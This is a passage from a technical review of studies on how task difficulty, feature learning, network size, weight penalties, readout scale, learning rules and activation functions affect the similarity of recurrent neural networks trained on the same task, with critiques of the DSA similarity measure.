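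Two checks confirmed that γ had the intended effect. As γ increased, the weights moved further from their starting values and the neural tangent kernel changed more. The kernel is a matrix that records, for every pair of outputs, how much a weight update that changes one also changes the other. Huang and colleagues compared the kernels before and after training by the cosine of the angle between them, which stays close to 1 in lazy learning.

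Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike. This is probably because networks with weak ("lazy") feature learning keep much of the activity produced by their random initial weights, while strong ("rich") feature learning replaces it with activity shaped by the task. But stronger feature learning also made the networks differ more in their weights and in their errors on longer trials.

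Harder tasks also led to stronger feature learning, with larger changes in the weights and the kernel. Difficulty may therefore make dynamics more alike partly by strengthening feature learning. Separating the two effects would require varying difficulty while holding the measured strength of feature learning constant.

### Network size and penalties

Larger networks usually learn more lazily, which would confound a comparison of sizes. Huang and colleagues therefore fixed γ at 1 and used the µP parameterization, which keeps feature learning roughly constant as width changes. Larger networks were then more alike at all three levels. With ordinary scaling, the 3-bit flip-flop task was an exception, because the widest networks learned more lazily and had less similar dynamics.

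A large network can copy a small one by leaving its extra units unused, so it has at least as many solutions available. The contravariance principle therefore doesn't explain the effect of size, and the agreement must come from which solutions training finds. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In the theory, the matrix of dot products between hidden states, averaged over units, approaches a single predicted matrix as width grows, so networks also approach one another. In networks trained to produce a cosine wave after an input pulse, the CKA between the measured and predicted matrices rose with width. However, the theory predicts only geometry, and it assumes a noisy form of gradient descent that has run until the distribution of weights settles.

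Penalties on the weights had the same effects as network size. Huang and colleagues added one of two penalties to the training error: λΣσ_i, where σ_i are the singular values of the recurrent matrix, or λΣ|w_i|, where w_i are the individual weights. The first favours matrices of low rank, and the second favours sparse ones, with many weights at or near 0. Both penalties reduced the spread at all three levels. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the penalties removing features that the task doesn't need.

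| Factor increased | Distance between dynamics | Distance between weights | Spread of errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Network size, with γ fixed | falls | falls | falls |
| Low-rank or sparse penalty | falls | falls | falls |

A penalty can also determine which solution the networks converge on. In Qian and Pehlevan's linear memory task, a penalty on weights alone favours the recurrent matrix αccᵀ, where c is the readout vector and α is a number below 1. Networks with the same readout would then have the same recurrent matrix. A penalty on activity is less restrictive. Qian and Pehlevan constructed an oscillating network whose activity penalty falls with network size in the same way as the chain-like solution's. Two networks trained with that penalty could therefore use different mechanisms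 and have similar penalties.

In a 2026 summary of their study, Huang and colleagues suggest using large networks, penalties or harder tasks to look for shared mechanisms, and small networks or lazy learning to model differences between individuals. The second suggestion needs to be checked against animals, because differences caused by random starting weights may not resemble differences among brains.

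### Weights that move apart as dynamics converge

To explain why weights differ more between networks trained on harder tasks, Huang and colleagues propose that good solutions to these tasks lie further apart in weight space, and that stronger feature learning moves networks further from their initial weights. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the difference to renumbered, rescaled and redundant units. Renumbering cannot be the cause, because the distance measure already accounts for it. Rescaling is a doubtful explanation, because rescaling a single tanh unit generally changes what the network computes. Redundant units could explain why weights differ, but not obviously why they differ more on harder tasks, which should leave fewer units redundant.

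Longer journeys may be enough. If two networks start from unrelated weights and training changes them in unrelated directions, then, leaving renumbering aside,

(distance between them)² = (distance at the start)² + 2 × (size of each change)².

With Huang and colleagues' standard starting weights, two 128-unit networks begin about 9.2 apart in weight distance. If training changes each network's weights by 5, the distance grows to 11.6, and if it changes them by 10, the distance grows to 16.9. Larger changes therefore put the networks' weights further apart, whether or not the good solutions are more scattered.

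The size of the weights also affects the rest of that column. Penalties shrink weights, and halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between them. To compare networks of different widths, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of recurrent weights, n². The distance between unrelated matrices with entries of typical size 1/√n grows only as √n, so after dividing by n² it falls by almost two thirds each time the width doubles. The fall in weight distance in larger or penalised networks is therefore weak evidence that their connections became more alike. It would be better to divide the distance by the overall magnitude of the two weight matrices.

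### Agreement in training, disagreement outside it

Huang and colleagues suspect that networks with stronger feature learning overfit the training trials. In delayed discrimination, sine-wave generation and path integration, the average and the spread of the errors on longer trials both rose with γ. Part of the increase in spread may reflect the larger errors. For example, errors of 0.08 and 0.12 have a spread of 0.02, and multiplying both errors by ten raises the spread to 0.2 without changing their ratio.

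Small differences in dynamics can also build up over time. Suppose one network keeps 99% of a stored value at each step and another, otherwise identical, keeps 99.9%. The DSA distance between them is 0.009. After 20 steps, they have kept 82% and 98% of the value, and after 40 steps, 67% and 96%. So two networks can have nearly the same fitted rule and still make quite different errors when the delay doubles. DSA also used only states from training trials, so it could not detect differences in parts of state space that the networks reach later.

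### How much depends on DSA

Huang and colleagues estimated the DSA distance that sampling alone can produce by randomly splitting each network's trials into two sets and comparing the sets. Both sets come from the same network, so the true distance between them is 0. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this baseline.

| Task | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.011–0.013 | 0.006–0.009 |
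| Delayed discrimination | 0.039–0.064 | 0.025–0.032 |
| Sine-wave generation | 0.057–0.102 | 0.048–0.073 |
| Path integration | 0.023–0.037 | 0.010–0.018 |

Distances between networks were about ten times the baseline on average, so sampling error cannot explain the differences between seeds. But the baseline is also lower for the hardest version of every task, by roughly a quarter to a half at the midpoints. Some of the fall in distances between networks may therefore come from a change in the scale of the measure. Dividing those distances by the baseline for the same condition would be a simple check.

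The inputs could also contribute, because DSA treats movement caused by the input as part of a network's own rule. Suppose each flip-flop channel receives a pulse with probability 0.3 at every step, with either sign equally likely. The best linear prediction of a stored bit is then 0.7 times its current value, even if the network holds the bit perfectly between pulses. This factor is the same for every network that performs the task, however it stores the bit. Adding channels adds directions with this factor, so the fitted matrices could become more alike without any change in mechanism. InputDSA could test whether this happens.

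When Huang and colleagues measured geometry with SVCCA instead, the four factors no longer had consistent effects. They attribute this to SVCCA not taking the order of states into account. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that their main result is about similarity as measured by DSA, not about the networks' internal activity in general.

An average distance also cannot show whether networks fall into groups. Suppose 50 networks form two groups of 25, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them. The average over all pairs is 0.51. If the groups instead contain 45 and 5 networks, the average falls to 0.18, although the groups are just as far apart. Huang and colleagues say that future work should examine tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions and test whether the factors they studied shift networks from one solution to another. Delayed discrimination would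 be a good first task, since Turner and colleagues found eight common types of solution to their version of it.

The study thus supports the contravariance principle for the average similarity of dynamics, as DSA measures it, and for the spread of errors on longer trials. It doesn't show that harder tasks leave fewer kinds of solution, and the networks' weights were farther apart on harder tasks.

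### The size of the readout weights

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found another influence on how much networks vary. For a single output, they write

z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the readout vector, ‖x‖ is the length of the activity vector, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the output must be 1 and the activity has length 10. A readout of length 0.1 requires ρ = 1, so the activity must point along the readout. A readout of length 1 requires only ρ = 0.1, so most of the activity can point elsewhere.

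Schuessler and colleagues call these two regimes aligned and oblique. The largest principal components of the activity produce the output in aligned networks, whereas small components produce it in oblique networks and the largest ones may do something different. In a task where the output must rotate clockwise or anticlockwise, the two largest components accounted for 99% of the output's variance in an aligned network but 0.5% in an oblique one. In the oblique network, activity along those two components rotated the same way in both conditions, even though the outputs rotated in opposite directions.

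Across five tasks, with five networks per condition, oblique networks differed more from one another than aligned ones did. The difference was largest in the rotation task and smallest in the flip-flop task. The comparison used a geometric distance, which doesn't by itself show that the dynamics differ. In the rotation task, however, the networks' main components also oscillated at different frequencies.

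These results agree with those for γ, because dividing the output by a larger γ has a similar effect to shrinking the readout weights. In feedforward networks, large readout weights lead to lazy learning. Schuessler and colleagues show that in recurrent networks the lazy solutions are unstable, and that training with noise gradually replaces them with oblique ones. They add that standard software starts with large readout weights. A researcher who uses the default may therefore see more variation between seeds than the task makes likely.

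The starting recurrent weights matter too. Some of the differences between aligned and oblique networks were less pronounced when the recurrent weights started small and activity initially died away. In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) trained 50-unit tanh networks on tasks such as logic operations on pulses and a one-bit flip-flop, and found that networks could solve the same task with different dynamics. Their recurrent weights started as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any vector it multiplies. With Huang and colleagues' standard start, by contrast, a weak signal shrinks to about 58% of its size at each step, and to less than 1% after ten. The tasks and measures in Jarne and Laje's study differ too much from those in Huang and colleagues' to show how much of the variety came from the orthogonal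 start.

### Learning rules and task settings

Gradient descent is not the only way to train a recurrent network. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao, in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, trained 1,920 networks in all and compared four methods:

- backpropagation through time;
- a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best networks with small random changes to their weights;
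- a Hebbian rule, which adjusts connections according to correlated activity and the error on each trial;
- Full-FORCE, which trains a network's units to imitate a second, random network that also receives the correct output.

The tasks required a decision about the average of a noisy stream, and in some versions a context cue marked which stream mattered. At the standard noise level, the learning rule made almost no difference to how the attractors were arranged. Grouping the networks by rule gave a silhouette score close to 0, meaning that networks trained with different rules differed about as much as those trained with the same rule. One of the rules, a genetic algorithm, uses no gradients, so the shared structure in these tasks cannot come from gradient descent alone.

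Input noise had a larger effect. With little noise, networks trained on a single stream had one stable point when the input was 0, so their evidence slowly faded after the stream stopped. With more noise, they had two stable points and could hold a decision indefinitely. The attractors differed between learning rules at low noise (silhouette score 0.45) but not at high noise (−0.03).

Harder tasks reduced the influence of noise. When McMahan and colleagues grouped gradient-trained networks by noise level, the silhouette score for attractors fell from 0.23 with one stream to 0.10 with two contexts and about 0 with three or more. This agrees with the contravariance principle. Geometry did not follow the same pattern. As the number of contexts rose from two to six, the SVCCA silhouette score between networks trained by gradient descent and by the genetic algorithm rose from 0.10 to 0.44, while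 their attractors remained similar. (The other two rules could not learn the task with more than two contexts.)

The activation function can change the mechanism a network learns. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained 100 networks for each of six designs, combining tanh, ReLU or sigmoid units with or without a rule that each unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory. In a context-dependent decision task, the fixed points of tanh networks were arranged differently from those of ReLU and sigmoid networks. The rule made the fixed points less varied in ReLU and sigmoid networks but not in tanh networks.

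To find the mechanism, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small circuit to the activity of the ten best networks of each design. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context cue inhibits the units that carry the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh circuits, it drives those units to the flat top of the tanh curve, where further input hardly changes their activity. Each fitted circuit used the same activation function as its network, which may have contributed to some of this difference. However, the circuits also predicted how the full networks would respond to stimuli outside the training range, and simulations confirmed these predictions. For example, stronger irrelevant stimuli began to influence the decisions of a ReLU network that had ignored weaker ones during training.
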